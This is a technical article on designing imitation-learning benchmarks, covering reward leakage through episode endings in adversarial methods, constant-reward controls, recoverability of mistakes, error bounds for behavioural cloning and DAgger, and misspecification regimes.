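| 1 → 2 | 1/2 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0.301 |
| 2 → goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.477 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the two paths earn

direct: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77  
looping: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06

The step back to state 1 has a reward of zero, so the learner can return there and collect 0.301 a second time. Using natural logarithms would multiply both totals by about 2.3 without changing their order.

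For the direct path to win, the rewards must satisfy

r(1 → 2) < ((1 − γ²) / γ) × r(2 → goal)

At the usual γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.0096, so 0.301 is about 30 times too large. With these rewards, the expert's path has the higher discounted return only if γ is below about 0.73.

Continuing to train the discriminator as the learner changes doesn't correct the problem. Suppose the learner copies the expert exactly. Then D is 1/2 on both of the expert's moves, and each gets a reward of 0.301. The direct path is worth 0.60 and the path with one loop 0.89, so maximising the reward would lead a perfect imitator away from the expert's behaviour. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived the corresponding condition for an expert path of any length. If a discriminator gives a fixed positive reward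 for every expert action and zero for anything else, looping near the end is at least as good as finishing whenever γ is 0.618 or more.

### Scores without any demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues also ran GAIL on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent got the same positive reward on every step and saw no demonstrations. It reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed their BC baseline.

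The agent probably learned to stay upright and little else. Hopper gives a bonus of 1 per healthy step, so a robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns about 1,000. Spencer and colleagues showed that BC does much better than that with plenty of data. The leak therefore distorts Hopper comparisons most when demonstrations are few, which is also when adversarial methods have their best claim to an advantage.

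The opposite failure appeared in a task where a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few steps as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality, and Kostrikov and colleagues used them without thinning. With the positive reward and no correction for endings, the agent failed completely.

In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (2022), the blogger amy12xx removed the part of GAIL's loss that uses the expert's data, so the discriminator gave a constant negative reward for every observation. With this reward, the agent quickly learned the task in several grid worlds and 3D mazes with image input, while a version of GAIL that used the demonstrations failed. That version may have been badly tuned, but an environment doesn't measure imitation if an agent can learn the task without the expert's data.

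Jena and colleagues give the most complete set of controls, on five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal. DoorKey adds a locked door and a key. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door and then the blue one, and the episode ends as soon as the blue one opens. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or lava. The table shows success rates over three seeds with 20 test episodes each. The "absorbing state" row shows results with Kostrikov and colleagues' correction.

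| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant, positive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| constant, negative | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

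Empty is useless as an imitation task because a constant negative reward solves it. A score of 0.97 on DistShift is less impressive than it looks, since an agent can score 0.65 without demonstrations. RedBlueDoors is much better. Constant rewards score nothing there and the best method scores 0.91, so what the agent learned came from the expert. The quickest way to end an episode of RedBlueDoors is to open the blue door first, which is a failure. A designer who cannot avoid early endings can at least make some of them failures that are easier to reach than success. This doesn't make the comparison of reward formulas fair, because the positive reward still fails on all five tasks.

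### Learned rewards for absorbing states

The correction that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed gives the end of an episode a learned value instead of zero. After the last step, the agent enters an extra "absorbing" state and stays there for ever. The observation gets one more number, which is 0 during the episode and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0. The experimenter adds this state to the demonstrations as well as to the learner's episodes, and the discriminator learns a reward for it like any other. The last step is then worth

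r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) / (1 − γ)

instead of r(s_T, a_T) alone.

This correction removes the reason to loop in the three-state example. For the perfect imitator, D is again 1/2 on the expert's moves, and it is now 1/2 in the absorbing state too. The direct path receives 0.301 on every step forever, for a total of 0.301 / 0.01 = 30.10. The looping path receives the same except for one step with no reward, so its total is 29.80. With this correction and a reward that can be positive or negative, the robot arm learned from the human demonstrations.

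Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested the correction on a much larger scale, as part of a study that trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. On five of the tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and a robot hand that turns a pen), agents that behave better tend to have longer episodes. On these five, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards without the absorbing state, but adding the absorbing state removed this advantage. Orsini and colleagues infer that much of the learning had come from the bias in the reward rather than from imitating the expert. Older rankings of adversarial methods on these tasks may therefore partly reflect the sign of each method's reward.

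The correction works poorly when an episode can end in several ways, because every ending leads to the same absorbing state. On GoToDoor it scored 0.26, about what an agent would get by opening one of the four doors at random. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the original might score higher.

The developers of imitation point out a more basic limit, which is that the correction gives all algorithms equal access to the leak but does not remove it. In MountainCar, the demonstrations contain the absorbing state and the learner's early episodes mostly don't, so the discriminator learns that ending is good. In CartPole, a falling learner reaches the absorbing state and the expert doesn't (provided the code does not count the time limit as an ending), so the discriminator learns that ending is bad. With the correction,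 every adversarial method can learn whether ending is good or bad, whatever its formula. This makes comparisons among them fairer, but CartPole still reduces to learning that one bit, which BC cannot use.

### Removing the leak from the environment

The fix is to make every episode last the same number of steps, whatever the agent does. In Gymnasium's Hopper, setting `terminate_when_unhealthy=False` is enough to keep the episode going to 1,000 steps even after a fall.

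Other tasks need a new reward as well. If CartPole gives +1 per step for a fixed 500 steps, every policy scores 500, so the reward must depend on whether the pole is up. The same applies to bonuses for staying healthy, so a fixed-horizon Hopper needs the corrected bonus described in Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*.

*seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a suite that applies this repair to widely used benchmarks. Besides some small diagnostic tasks, seals contains "renovated" environments. These have no side channels that reveal the reward, such as episode boundaries or a score in the observation, and their observations include everything needed to compute the reward.

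The on-screen score is the obvious way for Atari games to leak the reward, because an agent that learns from the screen can learn to read it. According to HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the suite's Atari games have constant-length episodes, but most still show the score. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* lists score masking for seven Atari environments, so users should check whether the game they choose hides the score. Software can also leak the reward. As amy12xx notes, Gym environments return extra information with each step, which may include a flag for a time-out or for success, and some training code reads it. The seals version of CartPole returns no such information and never signals that an episode has ended.

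The second rule addresses the opposite problem, where the learner has too little information. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* page explains that observations often omit some positions because the reward depends on them, so the algorithm has to infer them. A discriminator that sees only the observation may then be unable to represent the true reward. If a method fails in such an environment, it is hard to tell whether the method or the missing information caused the failure.

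Fixed horizons slow down reinforcement learning, because the agent spends time in states where the outcome is already settled. It is also unclear what an agent should do after it reaches the goal, as amy12xx points out, since the seals environments don't change the available actions. The benchmark's designer has to choose this behavior and include it in the demonstrations, for instance by having the expert hold the arm at the target until time runs out.

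Orsini and colleagues trained a learner on human demonstrations of two robot-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. People had ended each demonstration when they considered the task done, sometimes after more than 200 steps, but the learner's episodes always lasted exactly 200. Matching the human data exactly may therefore have been impossible, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that the learner had to make similar movements at a different speed. A fixed horizon should apply to the demonstrations as well as to the learner.

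### When early endings are acceptable

By default, imitation stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or a method that learns from human preferences on episodes of variable length. BC and DAgger are exempt. The user can override the check with `allow_variable_horizon=True`, and the developers give three situations where that may be appropriate:

- measuring the bias itself, by comparing variable and fixed horizons;
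- checking that the code still runs on such environments;
- tasks where the ending is trivial and the behaviour complex, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over.

In the third case they ask users to disclose the leak prominently.

Researchers still use tasks that end early. Recent papers such as *SD2AIL* rely on locomotion tasks that end at a fall by default, and robot manipulation trials usually stop when the task is done. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) improved a large vision–language–action policy, π0.5, on six simulated tasks and ended episodes on the simulator's success flag. They discuss the bias and describe how to shift a learned reward so that it is always negative and the agent has no reason to delay finishing.

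Scherer and colleagues' baselines also come close to a control for the leak. On most of the tasks, the reinforcement learning baselines got a constant −1 per step until success. The paper reports a regret score over 500,000 training steps, which ranges from 0 for a policy that always succeeds to 5 for one that never does. On Threading, a precise insertion task, their method scored 1.04 and the best baseline 3.67, so the learned reward added a great deal beyond its sign. But on Mug Cleanup, a baseline called ResFit scored 0.73 against their 1.06, so a negative constant and an informative ending were enough to beat the learned reward. The baselines started from a policy trained on demonstrations, so they still relied on an expert.

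### The constant-reward test

To run the clean version of this control, researchers can take the reinforcement learning algorithm inside the adversarial method, replace the learned reward with +1 on every step, and train without demonstrations for the usual number of steps and seeds. They can then repeat this with −1 and report the true return of both runs next to the scores of the random policy, BC and the expert. Both signs are necessary because in the grid worlds, training with +1 scored 0 everywhere and would have missed the leak that training with −1 exposed.

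With a fixed horizon of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, every policy gets a total of 100 under the +1 reward and −100 under the −1 reward. The agent has nothing to learn from, so both scores should stay near that of an untrained policy. If either is well above it, some ending or flag is still reaching the agent. With a variable horizon, the better of the two scores shows how much an agent can get from the ending alone. On Hopper that is about a third of the expert's return, so an adversarial method with a scaled return of 0.4 has shown very little imitation. On CartPole the +1 reward is the true reward, and a competent algorithm should pass the threshold of 475 that EnvPool's *Classic Control* gives for version 1.

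Low scores are weaker evidence than high ones. amy12xx tried several constant rewards on the image-based tasks and none worked, even though the altered GAIL loss had shown that the leak was there. Low scores can mislead in MountainCar too. Its true reward is −1 per step, but an agent that never happens to reach the flag within 200 steps gets −200 whatever it does, and learns nothing. A third run on the true reward with the same settings is therefore worth adding. If that run also fails, the low constant-reward scores may only mean that the algorithm could not solve the task.

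## Checking how much a single mistake costs

When an episode ends at a fall, the robot loses all the reward it could still have collected. This affects BC and DAgger too, although neither learns a reward. A method that learns to recover has no advantage if every mistake is final, and has little to improve if mistakes barely reduce the return. Anyone choosing an environment therefore needs to know how much one wrong action reduces the return.

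### Definitions of recoverability

Suppose the learner takes action a in state s at step t, and the expert controls the rest of the episode. Let Q_E(s, a) be the expected return from that step on. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the recoverability constant in these terms, with the maximum taken over all states, actions and steps:

μ = max [ Q_E(s, π_E(s)) − Q_E(s, a) ]

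If each step is worth at most one point, μ lies between 0 and T and is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake.

Spencer and colleagues write u for an upper bound on the same quantity. They use costs instead of rewards, which changes the sign but not the size. Swamy and colleagues use H, which many other papers use for the horizon. Their constant covers every function in the learner's reward class and also counts actions that do better than the expert's, so it is at least as large as μ when that class includes the true reward. A benchmark designer knows the true reward, so μ is more useful.

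All three constants depend on the expert as well as the environment. For example, a walking policy trained to regain its balance can recover from a stumble that would make another policy fall.

Spencer and colleagues also define "one-step recoverability", a different and often stricter condition. They need it for FAIL, an algorithm that matches the learner's next states to the expert's. It requires that, wherever the learner is now, some policy can bring its distribution of states close to the expert's after a single step. A car that has drifted out of its lane may need 20 steps to return. Its μ is about 20, which is small in an episode of 1,000 steps, but one-step recoverability fails.

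### From one mistake to a whole episode

The error bounds for BC and DAgger come from the performance difference lemma, which breaks the gap between expert and learner into single actions. Let the learner control the first k steps of an episode and the expert the rest. The expected return is J(π_E) when k = 0 and J(π) when k = T. Raising k by one hands over one more action, in a state that the learner has reached by itself. Adding up the changes gives

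J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_t E_π[ Q_E(s_t, π_E(s_t)) − Q_E(s_t, π(s_t)) ]

Each term is zero where the learner agrees with the expert and at most μ where it doesn't. If the learner disagrees on a fraction ε of the steps in its own episodes, the gap is at most μTε, which is the DAgger bound from the first section.

The lemma also works in the other direction, with the expert controlling the first k steps and the learner the rest:

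J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_t E_πE[ Q_π(s_t, π_E(s_t)) − Q_π(s_t, π(s_t)) ]

The states now come from the expert's episodes, as BC's training data does. But in Q_π the learner continues after the mistake, and nothing limits how badly it does from there. One disagreement can lose up to T points, so the gap is at most T × Tε = T²ε. Spencer and colleagues first state this bound with ε measured on the learner's states. That version also holds, because μ never exceeds T, but the BC training loss estimates the error on the expert's states.

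Swamy and colleagues derive a third bound for methods that match reward moments, and they count GAIL among these methods. A reward moment is the average value of some candidate reward function over an episode. If the learner and expert differ by at most ε per step on average under every candidate reward, the gap in total return is at most of order Tε.

| Method | What ε measures | Bound on the gap |
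|---|---|---|
| BC | share of wrong actions in the expert's states | T²ε |
| DAgger | share of wrong actions in the learner's states | μTε |
| Reward-moment matching | largest difference in average reward per step | Tε |

The third bound looks the best, but its ε is a difference in reward, which already includes the consequences of each mistake. If mistakes can't be undone, a tiny share of wrong actions can produce a large difference in average reward. Swamy and colleagues show that for some such problems, choosing wrong actions at a rate of κ leads to a gap of order κT². Keeping the gap at Tε then requires κ to shrink in proportion to 1/T.

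### LOOP and CLIFF

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the bounds with two small environments, LOOP and CLIFF. In LOOP, which has μ = 1, the aim is to spend as much time as possible in one state. A wrong action leads to a state that the expert never visited, and one correct action there leads back. In CLIFF, one wrong action leads to an inescapable state, so a mistake on the first step ruins the whole episode.

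Take T = 1,000, one point per step in the right state, and a mistake probability p of 0.0001 per step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the loss over the possible times of the first mistake. For CLIFF this gives

pT + p(1 − p)(T − 1) + p(1 − p)²(T − 2) + … = 48.4

so the learner loses about 48 steps per episode on average. If every mistake is undone at once, the loss is 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.1 steps. The same mistake rate is almost 500 times as expensive in CLIFF. In terms of reward moments, CLIFF has ε = 48.4/1,000, or 0.048, although only one action in 10,000 is wrong while the learner is still on the path.

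The average also doesn't show how the loss is spread across episodes. About 90% of the CLIFF episodes are perfect, and the rest lose about 500 steps each. Fifty test episodes would contain about five falls.

In LOOP, the expert returns in one step after a mistake, and so does a DAgger learner once the expert has labelled the unfamiliar state. BC has no data for that state. If there are two actions and the cloned policy happens to choose the wrong one every time, it stays there until the episode ends and loses 48 steps per episode, as in CLIFF. If it happens to choose the right one, it loses 0.1. Two training runs on the same data could therefore score very differently.

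### Which methods each environment favours

Spencer and colleagues compare three small environments in which the expert needs one step to recover, needs k steps, or cannot recover at all. Their worst-case bounds, worked out here for k = 10 with the same T and an error rate of 0.0001, are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Recovery | BC | FAIL | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| in 1 step | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
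| in 10 steps | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| impossible | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The BC figure is 100 instead of 48 because the general bound allows for mistakes concentrated at the start of the episode. DAgger has an advantage only in the first two environments, because its labels come too late in the third. The first environment does not distinguish FAIL from DAgger. If mistakes were corrected without any action by the learner, BC would also lose only 0.1, and all three methods would tie.

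This comparison gives every method the same error rate, but in practice the rates differ, and a cliff can favour methods that practise in the environment. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) models locomotion tasks and Atari games as cliffs, in which a wrong action leads to a terminal state with no reward. For a deterministic expert and a finite number of states |S|, it proves that one adversarial method has a gap of order min(1, √(|S|/m)) after m demonstrations, which does not grow with the horizon. The learner can reach the expert's later states only if it avoids wrong actions earlier, so the later part of a demonstration helps it choose the right action even in a state that no demonstration contains.

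The advantage disappears in their opposite example, where actions never change the state. A wrong action loses at most one point, and the learner can't infer anything about earlier choices from later states. The gap grows to order T × min(1, √(|S|/m)). With 100 states (|S|), 400 demonstrations (m) and 1,000 steps (T), the bound is half a point for the cliff and 500 points here, again ignoring constants.

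A cliff can therefore rank methods by how often they make a first mistake, but it doesn't measure how well they recover. Neither does an environment where mistakes correct themselves. A cliff also often comes with an informative ending, which helps adversarial methods for the reasons given in the previous section.

An environment reveals more when it includes both fatal and recoverable mistakes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, built an example in which the expert walks along the edge of a cliff and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action at the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a rest area, from which the agent can return if it knows how. The expert never enters the rest area, so the demonstrations don't show the way out.

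Li and Zhang simulated this with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps per episode, and averaged the results over 200 runs. They compared three methods:

- BC got stuck in the rest area, and still performed poorly when its data covered 80% of the slope.
- STAGGER, a version of DAgger that asks for one label per episode, kept falling off the edge early on and was slow to see the rest of the environment.
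- WARM-STAGGER, which starts from demonstrations and then asks for labels, did best once it had enough demonstrations of the edge. It needed only a few labels to learn the way out of the rest area.

### Early endings and sparse rewards

When an episode ends at a failure, the learner cannot recover, whatever the physics of the task. Spencer and colleagues' Hopper expert earns 3,554 points in 1,000 steps, or about 3.6 per step, so a fall at step 100 loses about 3,200 points. Turning off the early ending removes the information leak, but the loss may stay just as large. An expert trained on episodes that stop at a fall has never had to get up, so it may lie on the ground for the remaining 900 steps. Retraining the expert in the modified environment could lower μ, if the robot can physically stand up.

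Most states may be some distance from the point where a single mistake causes failure. In CartPole, one wrong push will rarely topple a pole that is nearly upright, because the expert can correct it on the next step. The same push near the 12° limit can end the episode. A single label for the whole environment, such as "recoverable", would hide this difference.

How much a mistake lowers the score also depends on how the reward is spread over the episode. With a dense reward, every step can earn something, so a mistake loses roughly the reward the agent would have earned in the time it takes to recover. With a sparse reward, such as one point for success at the end, a mistake either leaves the score unchanged or reduces it to zero. For example, a robot arm that drops a block gets full marks if it picks the block up again before the time limit, but zero if the block rolls out of reach.

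In CLIFF, with one point per step, a mistake probability of 0.0001 lowers the score by 4.8%. If the only reward is one point for still being on the path after 1,000 steps, the learner loses it in 9.5% of episodes, because a late fall now forfeits the whole reward, just as an early one does. Values of μ should therefore be divided by the maximum return before they are compared between tasks. A μ of 1 is negligible if the maximum return is 1,000, but it is the whole score if the only reward is a success flag. On tasks scored by success, the time taken to succeed is also worth recording, because the score leaves out delays.

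### What longer episodes can reveal

The T²ε bound suggests a simple test for compounding error, which is to lengthen the episodes and see whether BC falls further behind the expert. Foster and colleagues showed that this test is much less informative than it looks. They analysed BC trained with log loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. They assumed that the expert is deterministic, that the learner's class of policies Π contains the expert's policy (the realizable case), and that the learner uses one policy for all steps. If the total reward is at most R, then with probability 1 − δ the gap after m demonstrations is at most

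8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / m

With dense rewards, R equals T, so the gap grows in proportion to T instead of T². For 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 8.5% of the total reward, whether the episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The older analysis multiplies R by another factor of T, so for the same numbers it gives no guarantee for episodes longer than about 100 steps.

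The proof counts disagreements by episode instead of by step. The expert and learner take the same actions until they first disagree, so the probability that an episode contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. The learner loses at most R in an episode with a disagreement and nothing in the others. Log loss keeps this probability at around ln|Π|/m, however long the episodes are.

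This doesn't contradict the T²ε bound. If mistakes are spread evenly over an episode and the probability of making at least one is fixed, the rate per step falls roughly as 1/T. The CLIFF calculation held the rate at 0.0001, but a learner trained on longer demonstrations would see more data and might make fewer mistakes per step.

Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction does not generally improve results under these assumptions. They built an environment with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, in which every method, interactive or not, has a gap of order T/m for some reward function. Interaction can still help in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is random and hard to imitate but easy to correct on the second step, and DAgger needs only a few episodes while BC needs many demonstrations.

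The quadratic growth returns if the learner can use a different policy at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues proved a lower bound of order |S|T²/m for that case, which holds even if the learner can query the expert. They also point out that the classic 2010 example of quadratic compounding assumes a learner that makes mistakes at rate ε. When BC is trained on that example, it matches the expert after one demonstration. In a benchmark modelled on CLIFF, BC may likewise never make the serious mistake if the policy is easy to learn.

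When the expert is stochastic and rewards are dense, Foster and colleagues' bound is of order T√(ln|Π|/m), so the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap in points grows with T². No method can avoid this in general. People rarely act the same way twice in the same situation, so the more favourable result for deterministic experts may not apply to human demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory in four environments. For Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, they used horizons from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was 1 at every horizon. To satisfy the theory's assumptions, they gave the cloned network the same architecture as the expert's and had the expert always take its most likely action. The scaled gap between the expert's return and the clone's stayed about the same on Walker2d as the horizon grew and shrank slightly on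 BeamRider. A constant scaled gap means that the unscaled loss grows linearly with the horizon T.

The other two tasks became harder as they got longer. In Car, a vehicle must avoid obstacles, and a collision leads to a state it cannot leave. The gap grew slightly with the horizon. In Dyck, a small language model must close a series of brackets in the right order, and the gap grew clearly. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the policy itself. The complexity of the expert's network, measured from the size of its weights, rose strongly with length on Dyck and only mildly on Car.

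Under the theorem's assumptions, the upper bound on the scaled gap is the same at every horizon, even in CLIFF, so a flat curve doesn't show that mistakes do little harm. A rising curve may mean that something besides the number of steps changed, such as the task's complexity, or that an assumption fails, but it doesn't show the cause.

The amount of data also complicates the comparison. With a fixed number of demonstrations, 500-step episodes provide ten times as many state–action pairs as 50-step episodes. An experimenter could instead fix the number of pairs at 50,000, using 1,000 short demonstrations or 100 long ones. The bound on the scaled gap would then be ten times as large for the long episodes, even if the cost of a mistake stayed the same. A benchmark that varies the horizon should report both comparisons.

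### Replies to the Foster result

Li and Zhang object to counting whole demonstrations, because an interactive learner can ask for labels on individual states. With N labelled states, their bound for STAGGER is of order μT ln|Π|/N. The same number of labels makes only N/T complete demonstrations, so the BC bound becomes RT ln|Π|/N. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a recorded one, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ, which is 100 when R = 1,000 and μ = 10.

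The STAGGER experiments used four MuJoCo tasks with 1,000-step episodes and ten runs each. STAGGER matched or beat BC on several tasks with half as many labels, though the advantage was smaller on Ant and Hopper. Some of the advantage may come from more varied data. BC received its labels in order along each trajectory, so 400 labels cover less than half of one episode, while STAGGER's 400 labels come from 400 separate episodes. Giving BC 400 states, each from a separate expert episode, would show how much of the advantage comes from correcting the learner's own mistakes.

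Two other papers deal with learners that cannot represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that the error of log-loss BC can then grow with the horizon again, and that no loss summed over steps avoids this in general. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) traces the problem to rare situations, which can dominate the log loss in long episodes and make the learner perform worse in common ones.

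Continuous actions cause a more basic problem. Foster and colleagues' argument requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly for most of an episode, which is possible when the choice is left or right. But a torque is a real number, and a learned torque will almost never equal the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these small differences can grow exponentially with the horizon T. Its lower bound contains a factor of 1.05^T, up to a cap. The factor is about 11 after 50 steps and 130 after 100.

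This happens even though disturbances die out quickly in their environments, whether the expert is in control or nobody acts. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two possible systems it is controlling. Each system has its own expert, and the policy that stabilises one system can destabilise the other. The result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy, even if random noise of a fixed kind is added to the policy's actions.

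In the simulation, ordinary BC drifted further and further from the expert. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and it improved again when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Sending no commands at all gave larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and it eventually did better than every learned policy. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also keep errors from accumulating, even with ordinary BC.

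The expert recovers easily in this example, so μ is small, yet BC fails badly. A small μ means recovery is possible, but a cloned policy may not have learned how to do it.

### The forced-mistake test

The cost of a mistake can be measured directly from the definition of μ, provided the simulator can save and restore its state:

1. Run the expert and save about 100 states from different points in its episodes. Do the same with a trained BC policy, because it may reach states that the expert never does.
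2. From each saved state, let the expert play to the end of the episode ten times and average the return.
3. Restore the state, force one wrong action, and let the expert take over until the end. Repeat this ten times for each of several wrong actions.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the cost of that action in that state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the BC policy in control after the first action. In the reference runs, the first action should still be the expert's.

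Steps 2 to 4 estimate the differences in Q_E that appear in the DAgger bound. Step 5 estimates the differences in Q_π that appear in the BC bound. For a mistake at a random step of a 1,000-step episode, the small environments would give these average costs:

| Environment | Expert takes over | BC takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes correct themselves | 1 | 1 |
| LOOP, if BC chooses wrongly in the new state | 1 | about 500 |
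| CLIFF | about 500 | about 500 |

In a benchmark for recovery, many of the sampled states should look like the LOOP row. The expert's low cost there shows that recovery is possible, and BC's high cost leaves room for a better method. If both costs are low, methods can still differ in how often they make mistakes, but recovery will hardly affect the ranking. If both are high, the environment mostly tests how well a method avoids the first mistake.

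The result depends on which wrong action is tested. With a few discrete actions, the experimenter can try all of them. With continuous actions, the most relevant choices are the action the BC policy would take in that state and some larger errors. One wrong torque out of 1,000 may have almost no effect, so the test is worth repeating with the error held for 5 or 20 steps, with each duration reported separately. The results for these longer errors don't estimate μ, which is defined for a single action.

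The largest cost in the sample is a rough estimate of μ, and it will tend to be too low if the worst states are rare. Noise can also make it too high, so the cases with the largest costs need extra runs. The full distribution of costs is more useful than the maximum. An environment where 2% of mistakes are fatal and the rest cost five steps has almost the same μ as CLIFF, but methods can differ much more in performance on it. Mistakes near the end of an episode can cost little because little return remains, so each cost should also be reported as a share of the return still available at that point.

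With 200 states in total, five wrong actions and ten repetitions, the test takes 24,000 partial episodes, including the reference runs. At an average of 500 steps each, that is 12 million simulator steps, about half of what GAIL used in 2016 to learn one of the walking tasks. The test also needs an expert that can take over from any state, which is harder to provide. A trained policy can do this, and a motion planner often can. With human demonstrators, the designer would have to ask people to take over from a smaller sample of disturbed states.

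## Making the task hard in a way that methods can overcome

Even if mistakes in an environment are recoverable, it can't be used to rank methods if BC rarely makes any. On most standard locomotion tasks, BC with a large network and plenty of data nearly matches the expert, so a designer who wants a useful gap between them has to make the task harder, but risks making it too hard for every method. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes according to which kinds of method can succeed. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so the regimes concern errors that more data would not remove.

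### Three regimes

Two properties of a problem determine its regime. One is whether the expert is realizable, meaning that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. If it doesn't, the problem is misspecified, and the learner keeps making some mistakes however long it trains. A problem can be misspecified because the learner's network is too small, or because the expert saw something that the learner can't.

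The other property is how well the demonstrations cover the states that the learner reaches. The density ratio, C, measures this:

C = max over states s of (learner's share of time in s) / (expert's share of time in s)

Suppose a human driver spends 0.1% of the time near the edge of the lane and a cloned policy spends 5% there. The ratio for those states is 50. If the driver never went near the edge, the ratio would be infinite.

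A finite C limits how far BC can fall below what its training error suggests. If BC picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the expert's states, it does so in at most a fraction Cε of its own, because no state is more than C times as common there. Putting Cε into the DAgger bound, and keeping the general bound as a cap, gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ min(TCμε, T²ε)

With T = 1,000, a recoverability constant μ of 10 and ε = 0.001, BC's bound is 10C points until C reaches 100, and 1,000 points for any larger C. DAgger's bound at the same error rate is 10 points. The table shows which methods have a guarantee against compounding error if mistakes are recoverable.

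| Regime | BC | Simulator, no new expert labels | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert realizable | yes | yes | yes |
| Misspecified, C finite | only if C is small | yes | yes |
| Misspecified, C infinite | no | no | yes |

Only the middle row separates BC from methods that use a simulator without calling the expert again. If the expert is realizable, BC can bring ε down to zero, so multiplying it by C adds no error. If C is infinite, the recordings don't show what the expert would do in some states the learner reaches, and a simulator can't supply that information.

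In the middle regime, the recordings contain the correct actions, but BC gives those examples too little weight. A network that cannot fit every example will fit the 0.1% near the edge of the lane poorly. Running the learner in a simulator shows that it spends 5% of its time there, so a method can weight those examples 50 times as heavily and retrain. One version of ALICE, a family of algorithms that Spencer and colleagues propose, works this way. Its loss is at most Tμ(ε + γ), where ε is now the error on the reweighted examples and γ is the error in the estimated ratio.

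Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems fall in this regime, but they had no benchmark for it. ALICE starts from BC, which already did so well on the standard tasks that there was nothing left to improve.

A finite C may not be enough when the dataset is limited. With C at 50, the expert is near the edge in 0.1% of steps, which gives 25 examples in 25,000 recorded steps. If C were 5,000, the expert would be near the edge once in 100,000 steps, and most datasets of 25,000 steps would contain no examples. Offering fewer demonstrations can therefore move the same task from the middle regime to the hardest one.

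### A smaller network

The most direct way to create misspecification is to give the learner a smaller network than the expert's. Spencer and colleagues suggest something like this when they ask for the expert and learner to have different policy classes, with adequate coverage by the expert. BC then uses its limited capacity on the states the expert visits most, while DAgger uses it on the states the learner visits. The 2016 GAIL experiments may have been misspecified by accident because their networks were small.

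Limiting the network's size is artificial, though, because anyone who can run a larger network will. The limit is a fair test mainly where the hardware requires it, as on a small drone.

### The previous action as an input

If the previous action is added to the input, the learner could ignore it and still represent the expert. But the addition can do harm if the policy learns to repeat its previous action, as in the yellow-light example.

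The evidence from the standard benchmarks is weak, however. In Spencer and colleagues' experiments on Walker2d, the extra input lowered BC's return from 5,349 to 4,451, but the spread over seven seeds also rose from 634 to 1,491. If those spreads are standard deviations, the drop is about 1.5 standard errors, so this result alone doesn't establish that the task exposes the problem.

Researchers disagree about why cloned policies fail. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine argued that these policies misidentify the causes of the expert's actions. In their view, the telltale sign is that a policy with more information performs worse once it acts for itself. They proposed intervening to find the true causes.

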